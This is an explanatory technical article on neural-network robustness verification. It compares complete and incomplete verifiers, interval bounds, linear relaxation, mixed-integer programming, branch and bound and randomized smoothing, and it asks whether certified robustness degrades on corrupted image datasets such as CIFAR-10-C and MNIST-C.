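# Does Brittleness on Corrupted Data Also Affect Complete Neural-Network Verification?

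## The question and the background it needs

Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network gives the same answer on every input in a stated region. For image classifiers, the region is usually a small neighbourhood of one picture, and the purpose is to show that an attacker limited to small changes cannot alter the picture's label. Researchers mostly measure how well this works on clean test images from the same source as the training images. Images taken outside the laboratory can have fog, blur, frost or poor contrast, and far fewer studies examine how well verification works on them.

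In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) studied randomized smoothing, a method that certifies the majority vote of a network over many randomly noised copies of an image. They found that its guarantees shrink sharply on images with fog, low contrast and similar corruptions. Randomized smoothing is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the image is robust or shows that a harmful change exists. In their last section, Sun and colleagues wrote that they expected brittleness on out-of-distribution data (data unlike the training data) to affect complete verification as well. They cited *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey built around a benchmark of more than 20 verification and training methods, but did not run a complete verifier.

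The preprint has only one version, dated 1 December 2021, and it contains the sentence. The published version, *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing Under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision under a new title. It omits the sentence, and its conclusion no longer mentions complete verification. Sun and colleagues instead propose extending the work to certificates for other measures of distance, spectral deformations and semantic transformations. They still cite the survey by Li and colleagues, in support of a remark about training techniques.

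The printed paper does claim more broadly that the findings carry over to certification by interval bound propagation, a technique that pushes a range of pixel values through the network layer by layer. An appendix by Sun and colleagues supports this with a test of one such method, CROWN-IBP, on a fairly small network, but that method is also incomplete. The 2021 expectation is a conjecture that its authors left out of the published paper and never reported testing. Leaving it out doesn't amount to withdrawing it, and they could have done so for many reasons, including lack of space.

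### What a certificate covers

An image classifier takes an image, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction, F(x) for an image x, is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier predicts the wrong class.

Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance and a limit. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ distance. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 for small colour photographs, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files, and to 0.3 for handwritten digits, which tolerate much larger changes. Sun and colleagues use the Euclidean or ℓ2 distance, the square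 root of the sum of the squared changes, so their radii are not directly comparable with 8/255.

A certificate for x at radius ε is a proof of one statement:

F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

A counterexample is an image in the ball that violates the statement. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample in its ball, which Li and colleagues describe as producing no false positives. Probabilistic methods are sound only up to a small error rate. Sun and colleagues, for example, allowed theirs a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each image. A sound verifier may still fail to certify a robust image, but one that is also complete will certify every robust image if given enough time.

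The statement above does not mention the image's true class. Li and colleagues define verification more strictly. Their verifier receives the image with its true label and must refuse to certify it if the network gives any image in the ball, including the original, a different class. A misclassified image can therefore never be certified. This definition suits a benchmark, where every test image has a label. A car on a foggy road has no true label to give the verifier, so one can prove only that the prediction stays constant, whether or not it is correct. Here "certificate" has the looser meaning, a proof that the prediction stays constant, because the difference between the two meanings matters a good deal once the data are corrupted.

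A certificate also belongs to one input. Suppose a verifier has certified a photograph at 8/255, and the camera then delivers the same scene a little brighter, with 0.1 added to every pixel. On the 0-to-255 scale 0.1 is 25.5 steps, so the brighter image lies about 25/255 from the original, more than three times the radius. It is outside the ball and the certificate has no bearing on it. The balls around the two images do not even touch, since for that the images would have to lie within 16/255 of each other. (Pixels already above 0.9 stop at 1, but the largest change is still 0.1 as long as some pixel has room for it.)

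The gap looks wider in Euclidean distance. A 32 × 32 colour photograph with three values per pixel has 3,072 numbers, and adding 0.1 to all of them moves the image by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested on clean photographs of this size have average certified radii of roughly 0.5, counting wrong predictions as zero.

With a handwritten digit and ε = 0.3, the same brightening stays inside the ball, so the certificate for the clean digit guarantees that the brighter one gets the same prediction. It does not certify the brighter digit at 0.3, because some images within 0.3 of the brighter digit are as far as 0.4 from the clean one, and the certificate does not cover those. It does certify the brighter digit at 0.2, because every image within 0.2 of the brighter digit is within 0.3 of the clean one. In general, a certificate at ε for one image implies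 a certificate at ε − d for any image at a distance d < ε from it.

Few corruptions change pixels by so little. Rotating a white digit on a black background by a visible angle turns some pixels from black to nearly white. That change spans almost the whole pixel scale, so the rotated image lies outside the ball of radius 0.3 around the original.

### From single images to a test set

Plain accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at ε. Exact robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample in their ε-ball, whether or not anyone has proved it. Its value lies between the other two.

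In an invented example, a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. Of these 80, 22 have a counterexample in their ball and 58 do not, and the verifier certifies 50 of the 58. Plain accuracy is 80%, exact robust accuracy is 58% and certified accuracy is 50%. The verifier may also prove that the prediction is constant in the balls around 6 of the 20 misclassified images. Those proofs are valid, but certified accuracy does not count them.

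For a sound verifier, certified accuracy is at most exact robust accuracy, which is at most plain accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a counterexample that exists. Li and colleagues therefore treat attack and verification as two ways to estimate the same quantity.

Randomized smoothing returns a radius for each image, where many other verifiers answer yes or no at a fixed ε. The customary summary is therefore the average certified radius, or ACR. For N test images with true labels yᵢ and certified radii CR(xᵢ),

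ACR = (1/N) · Σ CR(xᵢ) · 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Four images with radii 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, of which the classifier gets the last one wrong, give (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.35. The same figure comes out as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

The ACR can fall because the radii shrink or because the classifier makes more mistakes. If fog left all four radii in the example unchanged but made the first prediction wrong, the ACR would drop from 0.35 to 0.15. A reader who sees only the two averages cannot tell why the ACR fell.

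### The corrupted test sets

A corruption shift is a change to the test data, such as fog, blur, noise or altered contrast, that the training data did not contain. Unlike an attack, it is not chosen to fool the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) builds its benchmark on this distinction, measuring performance on common corruptions rather than worst-case perturbations.

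The set that matters most here is CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C consists of its 10,000 test images after the application of a corruption program. Sun and colleagues used 15 corruption types from it:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
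- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the test set, or 750,000 images. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images of each corruption in the data files have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists 19 types for CIFAR-10-C, and 15 for the parallel set ImageNet-C plus four extra for validation. An average "over CIFAR-10-C" can therefore cover either 15 or 19 types, and a careful comparison has to state which.

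*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, reports that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32, and Li and colleagues put the dataset at the upper end of what complete verifiers could handle when they wrote. A complete verifier's results on CIFAR-10-C may therefore be a poor guide to large photographs.

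MNIST-C does the same for handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions, including rotation, shear and spatter, to the test set of MNIST, the standard collection of small grey-scale digits. They chose corruptions that leave the digit readable to a person. They also found that several published defences against adversarial examples made networks markedly worse on the corrupted digits. Networks are usually trained without seeing the corruptions. For example, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports the average certified radius on all 15 corrupted copies for base classifiers trained only on plain MNIST.

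In such an experiment, the corruption first replaces the image x with a corrupted image c(x). The verifier then tries to prove that the prediction is constant within a ball of radius ε around c(x). Fog usually moves the image much further than ε, but the ball around the foggy image is no larger than the ball around the clean one. The verifier therefore doesn't have to account for fog unless the statement it must prove includes the fog.

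### Three things "brittleness" could mean

When someone claims that certified robustness is brittle on corrupted data, the claim could be any of the following.

(a) Issued certificates become false, meaning that the verifier has certified an image but a counterexample exists inside the certified ball. This would be a failure of soundness.

(b) Fewer correct predictions can be certified on corrupted inputs, so certified accuracy, or the average certified radius, is lower on the corrupted test set than on the clean one. This can happen because the network classifies fewer images correctly or has more counterexamples close to the images it classifies correctly. It can also happen because the verifier fails to prove robustness that exists.

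(c) The verifier certifies wrong predictions. For example, the network classifies a lorry in fog as a ship, and the verifier correctly proves that it will do so for every input in the ball. The danger is that a user may take "certified" to mean that the prediction is right.

The measurements of Sun and colleagues concern meaning (b), because the average certified radius counts every wrong prediction as zero and so cannot measure (c). Their 2021 sentence about complete verification could have any of the three meanings, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

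The invented test set shows how the three senses of brittleness can differ. On the clean images, the verifier certified 50 correct predictions and 6 wrong ones. Suppose that in fog the network classifies 55 of the 100 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 25 of those predictions and 15 of the 45 wrong ones. Certified accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, which is brittleness in sense (b). The share of certificates given to wrong predictions rises from 6 in 56 to 15 in 40, which is brittleness in sense (c). To show brittleness in sense (a), one would have to find an image inside at least one of the 40 certified balls on which the prediction changes.

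## Telling a complete verifier from an incomplete one

Both kinds of verifier are sound, so they differ only in what a negative answer means. Li and colleagues define a verifier as taking a network, an image x₀ with its true label y₀ and a radius ε, and returning true or false. Soundness requires it to return false whenever the network assigns a class other than y₀ to some image within ε of x₀. If it returns false only in that case, it is complete. An incomplete verifier may also return false because its method was too weak to find a proof.

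Incomplete verifiers can fail to certify a robust image, an error that complete verifiers do not make. Li and colleagues call this error a false negative, as do Maleki and colleagues (2026) in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) regard it as a false alarm and so call it a false positive in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods.

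Most verifiers work on an equivalent problem, which is to find the smallest margin by which the true class beats a rival. Write f(x)_y for the score that the network gives class y. For each rival class y′, Li and colleagues define

M(y₀, y′) = the minimum of f(x)_y₀ − f(x)_y′ over all x in the ball.

If M is positive for every rival, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so the image is robust. With ten classes, this takes nine minimisations, one per rival. A method that computes M exactly is complete. Incomplete methods usually compute a lower bound on M instead. If this bound is positive for every rival, the image is robust, but if it is negative for some rival, M could still be positive or negative. For an unlabelled image, the network's own prediction replaces y₀.

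### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to compare on a margin with a single input number:

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 4).

ReLU(z), the standard nonlinear step in image classifiers, is the larger of z and 0. Here, a neuron is a unit that applies ReLU. Suppose a two-class network has margin m, and the input to certify is x = 0 with ε = 1, so the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. The margin at x = 0 is 0.6, so the network classifies that input correctly. The task is to find out whether m stays positive on the whole interval.

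A neuron is stable over a region if its input keeps one sign there, and unstable if the input takes both signs. A stable neuron is linear over the region, so all the difficulty of verification comes from the unstable ones. The third neuron's input, 2x − 4, runs from −6 to −2, so the neuron outputs 0 throughout the ball and can be ignored there. The first neuron's input runs from −1 to 1 and the second's from −3 to 1, so both are unstable.

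### Interval bound propagation

The fastest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies the positive weights by the previous layer's lower limits and the negative weights by its upper limits. For the upper limit it does the reverse. ReLU then replaces negative limits with 0. This takes four matrix–vector products per layer, which is about as much compute as running the network.

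In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) both lie between 0 and 1. The margin subtracts the first and adds the second, so its lower bound is 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, the method cannot certify the input.

The bound is low because it combines ReLU(x) = 1, which holds only at x = 1, with ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only when x is at most 0.5. Interval bounds ignore how two neurons depend on the same input, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer. According to Li and colleagues, the bounds become trivial on networks of the size used for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs. On networks trained specifically for interval bounds, however, the method certifies almost as much as the tighter linear methods.

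### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each unstable neuron between straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These lines form a triangle around the bent graph of ReLU. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term relaxation error for the area between such lines and the true function.

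For the first neuron of the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second neuron enters the margin with a plus sign, so only its lower lines matter, and these give ReLU(2x − 1) ≥ max(0, 2x − 1). Together,

m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + max(0, 2x − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.6 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.15. This is better than −0.4 but still negative, so linear relaxation does not certify the input either. At x = 0.5 the upper line gives 0.75 for the first neuron, whose true output is 0.5. This difference of 0.25 fully accounts for the gap between the bound of −0.15 and the true margin of 0.1 at that point.

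Finding the minimum exactly as above requires a linear program, that is, minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Li and colleagues report that this takes several hours to several days for a single image on a typical CIFAR-10 network. Faster methods, of which CROWN is the best known, replace the two lower lines with a single line y ≥ αz, where α is any number between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives

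m(x) ≥ (0.1 − α) + (2α − 0.5)x,

and the minimum over the interval is (0.1 − α) − |2α − 0.5|. With α = 0 the result is −0.4, no better than intervals. With α = 0.25 the coefficient of x vanishes and the result is −0.15, the same as for the full triangle. On a real image, the method works backwards through the layers until it has one linear function of all the pixels. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so no solver is necessary. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain, every permitted α gives a valid bound. A program can therefore improve the slopes step by step and stop at any time without losing soundness.

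No choice of slopes can do better than the linear program. Li and colleagues cite a proof of this limit, known as the convex barrier. They also report that even the linear program usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete verifier does. Multi-neuron relaxations can exceed the limit by constraining several neurons jointly, but they require more computation and are still incomplete when used alone.

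### Mixed-integer programming

A small addition to the linear program makes it exact. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable neuron with a switch a that may only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The constraints therefore reproduce ReLU exactly. The variable a is unnecessary for a stable neuron.

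The example has two unstable neurons and so two switches, a for the first and b for the second. There are four combinations:

| a | b | Inputs covered | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

The last combination would require x to be at most 0 and at least 0.5, which is impossible. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1, and since this is positive, the input is robust.

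If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a add up to 2y ≤ x + 1, the upper line of the triangle, and the bound falls back to −0.15. Tjeng and colleagues note the general result in a footnote. The incomplete linear program and the complete mixed-integer program thus differ only in whether the switches must be whole numbers.

A solver does not have to go through every combination. Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier on a small MNIST network trained for robustness, at ε = 0.1. It took 3.52 seconds per image on average and explored no nodes of the search tree for at least half of the images. When they computed the limits l and u over all valid images instead of over the ball, the average time rose to 57.96 seconds, the average number of nodes rose from about 2 to about 650, and 0.47% of the images reached the 1,200-second time limit. Tight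 limits matter this much because they show that many neurons are stable.

Tjeng and colleagues used this method to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, which nobody had done before. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others.

### Branch and bound

Most current complete verifiers combine fast incomplete bounds with case splitting. The procedure, called branch and bound, works as follows:

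1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region, for example with a linear relaxation. Compute an upper bound by running the network on an actual point of the region.
2. If the lower bound is positive, the region is finished. If the upper bound is negative, the point is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and divide the region into the part where the neuron's input is negative and the part where it is not. Return to step 1 for each part.

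The input is robust if every part ends with a positive lower bound.

In the example, the first pass gives a lower bound of −0.15 and, from running the network at x = 0, an upper bound of 0.6. Neither settles the matter, so the verifier splits on the sign of x, which is the input of the first neuron. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.6. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is simply x, and the relaxation of the second gives

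m(x) ≥ 0.6 − x + max(0, 2x − 1),

which is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.1. Both parts have positive bounds, so the proof is complete after a single split. Since m(0.5) is 0.1, the bound is also the exact minimum. The second neuron is still unstable in the right-hand part, but the verifier has no need to split it.

Sound bounds and exhaustive splitting do not by themselves guarantee completeness. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the process can fail even if it considers every possible subregion, whereas earlier work had taken completeness for granted. In the example, suppose that the verifier uses intervals in step 1 and has already split both neurons. On the part from 0.5 to 1, the margin is x − 0.4, whose minimum is 0.1. Intervals still give a lower bound of 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, and no unstable neuron is left to split. A linear program on this part would find 0.1 at once. Dividing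 the input range into ever shorter pieces would also work here, but for images with thousands of pixel values it is far less efficient than splitting neurons.

The two complete verifiers that matter most in what follows, alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB, avoid the slow linear programs in another way. Wang and colleagues developed the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2021 verification competition. Plain CROWN cannot use the information that a split provides, such as "the input of neuron 17 is not negative". Their method adds a penalty term to the linear function, with an adjustable weight β that is never negative. The term is zero or less at every point that satisfies the split, so adding it never raises the function there, and the minimum over the whole ball remains a valid lower bound for those points. The program then tunes α and β together to raise the bound. It runs on graphics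 processors, and Wang and colleagues measured speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programs.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, which adds multi-neuron constraints through a third set of adjustable weights. Each bound takes more computation but is tighter, so the verifier needs fewer splits. The gain is greatest on larger networks and on those whose training did not favour verification, where splitting one of many unstable neurons improves the bound very little. Ferrari and colleagues report up to 28% higher certified accuracy than earlier verifiers on such networks. MN-BaB also has a new rule for choosing the next neuron to split, which favours neurons on which the multi-neuron constraints have the most effect and accounts for the computation each split requires.

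Completeness also depends on the network's activation function. Ferrari and colleagues note that branch and bound gives a complete verifier only for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. Once every ReLU neuron has been assigned a sign, the network is linear on the part of the input region where those signs hold. A sigmoid stays curved however finely the region is split.

### Randomized smoothing

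Randomized smoothing certifies G, the majority vote of the network F over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The certificate does not cover F itself, and the method does not compute bounds on F's margin.

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the prediction of G is the same for every image within Euclidean distance

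R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

The proof is based on the worst network that fits the two probabilities. Moving the image by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by r. Among networks that give the top class probability p_A at the original image, that probability falls fastest when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. In that case, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Similarly, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R, and at any smaller distance the top class must still be more likely.

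With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the radius is only 0.13, although the prediction is the same. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the method runs F on many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious estimate. Smoothing is a probabilistic verifier because there is a small chance that this estimate is too high.

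Smoothing is incomplete because the formula for R depends on F only through two probabilities, so R must hold for the worst-case network with those probabilities. A real network rarely resembles that worst case, so the prediction of G may stay constant far beyond R. More noisy copies make the estimate of p_A more precise but cannot close this gap, whereas a complete verifier can close its gap with more time.

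Smoothing needs only the network's predictions and no knowledge of its layers. In the survey by Li and colleagues, it is the only approach that certifies useful radii on ImageNet. It does much worse when the limit on changes applies to each pixel value separately. A Euclidean radius of R guarantees the prediction when every pixel value changes by at most R/√d, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so a radius of 0.32 becomes about 1.5/255, which is below 2/255, the smallest radius commonly tested on that dataset.

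### Why a complete answer can take too long

Li and colleagues state that complete verification is NP-complete. Anyone with a counterexample can confirm it quickly by running the network once. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can decide for every network whether a counterexample exists in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The best known worst-case running times of complete verifiers for ReLU networks double with each additional neuron. Li and colleagues also cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

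Branch and bound has this problem because every split can double the number of parts. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the result as a search tree of exponentially increasing size, which verifiers need many heuristics to prune. The worst case is not typical, though. The three neurons in the example could produce 2³ = 8 sign patterns, but only three occur in the ball, and the verifier finished after one split. How far a real verifier gets depends mostly on the network. According to Li and colleagues, the best complete verifiers handle networks with about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the networks were trained to be easier to verify, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers if they were not.

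Meng and colleagues describe a choice among soundness, completeness and reasonable running time. Developers usually give up one of them. Early complete verifiers gave up reasonable running time, and most later methods give up completeness.

Anyone who runs a complete verifier on thousands of images has to set a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues write that complete verifiers with a time limit "behave like incomplete verifiers", because they resolve only some of the queries. Each query then ends in a certificate, a counterexample or a timeout. If a timeout is recorded as "not verified", that answer no longer implies a counterexample, and the tool no longer meets Li and colleagues' definition of a complete verifier. Extending the limit still lets the verifier answer more queries, whereas an incomplete method that has returned "not proved" gains nothing from extra time unless the method also changes.

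Certified accuracy alone doesn't show whether a verifier is complete. In the invented test set of the previous section, the verifier certified 50 of the 58 robust images. The 8 missing certificates could come from the loose bounds of an incomplete method or the timeouts of a complete one, and certified accuracy would be 50% either way. A fall in certified accuracy on harder images can therefore come from the time limit alone. Checking for this requires counting the counterexamples and the timeouts.

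A tighter verifier can even certify fewer images alone than in combination with a looser one, for similar reasons. Maleki and colleagues tested a fast linear method and a slower semidefinite method, which is a tighter convex relaxation, on an MNIST network. The linear method alone certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the two in sequence 36%. In principle the semidefinite method should certify every image that the linear one does, but its solver failed to converge on some images. Running the linear method first also reduced the total time from 156 to 72 minutes.

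Rounding also weakens the guarantees. Soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Li and colleagues report two studies which found that some complete verifiers are unsound under floating-point arithmetic, and that someone can exploit this to obtain false certificates. Meng and colleagues found that only a few of the methods they surveyed accounted for rounding.

### How large the gap is in practice

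The clearest measurement of the difference comes from Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training networks that are easy to certify. They trained a convolutional network with seven layers on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They then certified each network at 2/255 with intervals, with CROWN-IBP (which uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final bound) and with MN-BaB, at a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. To save time, they ran MN-BaB only on images that the two cheaper methods had failed to certify, so its row includes their certificates. The last row gives accuracy under attack, which no sound verifier can exceed. The figures for four of the networks are percentages of the test images:

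| Measure | Trained with IBP | Trained with CROWN-IBP | Trained with SABR | Trained with MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 67.49 | 67.60 | 77.86 | 78.82 |
| Certified by intervals | 54.22 | 49.92 | 12.12 | 0.62 |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP | 54.57 | 54.86 | 44.79 | 23.31 |
| Certified by MN-BaB | 55.99 | 57.11 | 63.61 | 64.41 |
| Accuracy under attack | 56.10 | 57.28 | 65.56 | 67.69 |

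The first two methods train the network against interval bounds or CROWN-IBP bounds over the whole ball. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example within the ball. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the error under attack and the error according to interval bounds, with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval term in this experiment.

In the last column, intervals certified 0.62% of the images, CROWN-IBP 23.31% and MN-BaB 64.41%, all on the same network. At least 64.41% of the images are therefore robust, so intervals certified fewer than one in a hundred of the robust images, and CROWN-IBP certified about a third. Someone who had only the interval result would conclude that the network has almost no robustness, although it is the most robust of the four. The interval row and the MN-BaB row rank the four networks by certified accuracy in opposite orders.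 For a network trained with plain IBP, by contrast, the choice of verifier changes the result by less than two percentage points.

The exact robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network lies between 64.41% and 67.69%. For the remaining 3.28% of images, the attacks found no counterexample and MN-BaB found no proof. The same gap is 0.11% for the IBP network. Adding a second complete verifier does not narrow the gap much. On one CIFAR-10 test at 2/255, Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound tool, and the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images. They note that both tools use the same principles, so their agreement does not show that the other images are impossible to certify. The extra certificates also take time to compute, and certifying the MTL-IBP network took about 75 hours.

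The result for ordinary adversarially trained networks is much worse. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images but does nothing to make it easy to verify. The standard version reached 88.67% plain accuracy and 72.41% under attack at 2/255, higher than any network in the table. Yet MN-BaB certified none of the first 10 test images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues reported the certified accuracy as approximately zero. For this network, a complete verifier with a time limit shows only that the exact robust accuracy is between roughly zero and 72%.

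Ten images are a small sample. If they were drawn at random, ten failures would still be compatible with a true certification rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% level. But the result was the same for both methods of adversarial training and all five combinations of dataset and radius that Mao and colleagues tested, so the rate is probably low. A likely reason is the number of unstable neurons, which branch and bound has to split. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many of them as an adversarially trained one. Size matters too. The networks in this benchmark have more than 10 million parameters, and Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for adversarially trained networks when the networks are small.

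## What the systematic comparisons cover

Three large comparisons, each running many methods under one protocol, are relevant to whether complete verifiers have been tested on corrupted images, but none gives certified accuracy on such images. Li and colleagues, whose survey Sun and colleagues cited when they stated their expectation, classify the existing verifiers and test a selection. Mao and colleagues compare ways of training networks that are easy to certify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of an annual contest between verification programs.

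| | Li and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the verifiers | 100 clean CIFAR-10 images (500 for smoothing) | Clean test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Selected clean test images, and many tasks without images |
| Time limit per query | 60 seconds | 1,000 seconds | Varies; 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 |
| Complete and incomplete methods on the same networks | Yes, if deterministic | Yes, if deterministic | Only whole programs, most of which combine both |
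| Randomized smoothing | Yes, on other networks | No | No |
| Corrupted images | None | For plain accuracy only | None that they describe |

### The distance between smoothing and complete verification

Li and colleagues sort verifiers first into complete and incomplete, then into deterministic and probabilistic, then by the kind of network they accept, and finally by technique. Some complete verifiers pass the whole problem to a general solver, for example as a mixed-integer program. Others extend the simplex method for linear programs by repairing violated ReLU constraints one at a time and splitting a neuron when a repair fails. The rest use branch and bound. Deterministic incomplete verifiers include linear and semidefinite relaxations and methods that bound how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Every probabilistic method is a form of randomized smoothing, and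 at the time of the survey nobody had built a verifier that was both probabilistic and complete.

Sun and colleagues measured an incomplete, probabilistic method and predicted how complete, deterministic methods would behave. The method they measured also certifies a majority vote instead of the network itself, and usually uses a different distance measure. If the radii of a smoothed classifier shrink in fog, any of these features could be responsible. Their appendix test of CROWN-IBP is closer to complete verification, because that method is deterministic and certifies the network itself.

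Li and colleagues' survey doesn't compare deterministic verifiers and smoothing directly. It tests them on different groups of networks because the two kinds of certificate mean different things and apply to different systems. A shared test would also be hard to make fair, because the training method would largely determine which approach did better. A network trained for smoothing predicts well on noisy images but may have many unstable neurons, which slow a complete verifier down. A network trained for linear relaxation has few unstable neurons but no particular ability to classify noisy images, so smoothing certifies little on it.

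### Scale and tightness on the same networks

Li and colleagues measure a method's scale by the largest dataset on which it has certified images at a radius of at least 1/255. Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound reach CIFAR-10, while the extended simplex method stops at MNIST. Intervals and CROWN reach TinyImageNet, whose photographs are 64 × 64 pixels. Li and colleagues also rank the deterministic incomplete methods by tightness. Bounds on the rate of change rank below even intervals, and semidefinite relaxations fall between full linear programs and multi-neuron relaxations. This order rests partly on proofs and partly on experiments, so it is a guide to typical behaviour. A corrupted CIFAR-10 image has the same number of pixels as a clean one, so input size is no obstacle to the missing test of complete verification on corrupted data.

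The benchmark puts numbers on the trade-off. Li and colleagues built seven network designs for CIFAR-10, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, and trained each in two ways: adversarially, and with CROWN-IBP. They gave every deterministic verifier the same 100 test images, a radius of 8/255 and 60 seconds per image, and counted a timeout as a failure. The two complete verifiers in the printed results are the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues and AI², a tool from 2018 that the survey lists under branch and bound. These are the figures for the smallest and the largest design, in percent:

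| Measure | 50 neurons, adversarial | 50 neurons, CROWN-IBP | 200,000 neurons, adversarial | 200,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 33 | 31 | 66 | 46 |
| Accuracy under attack | 22 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| Certified by mixed-integer program | 19 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by AI² | 19 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by CROWN | 15 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by intervals | 0 | 27 | 0 | 28 |

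On the smallest design, the complete verifiers did at least as well as the other methods under both kinds of training. On the largest design with CROWN-IBP training, intervals, the loosest of the four methods, certified 28 of the 100 images, while the complete verifiers certified none. The complete verifiers failed because they could do so little in a minute, not because the network lacked robustness.

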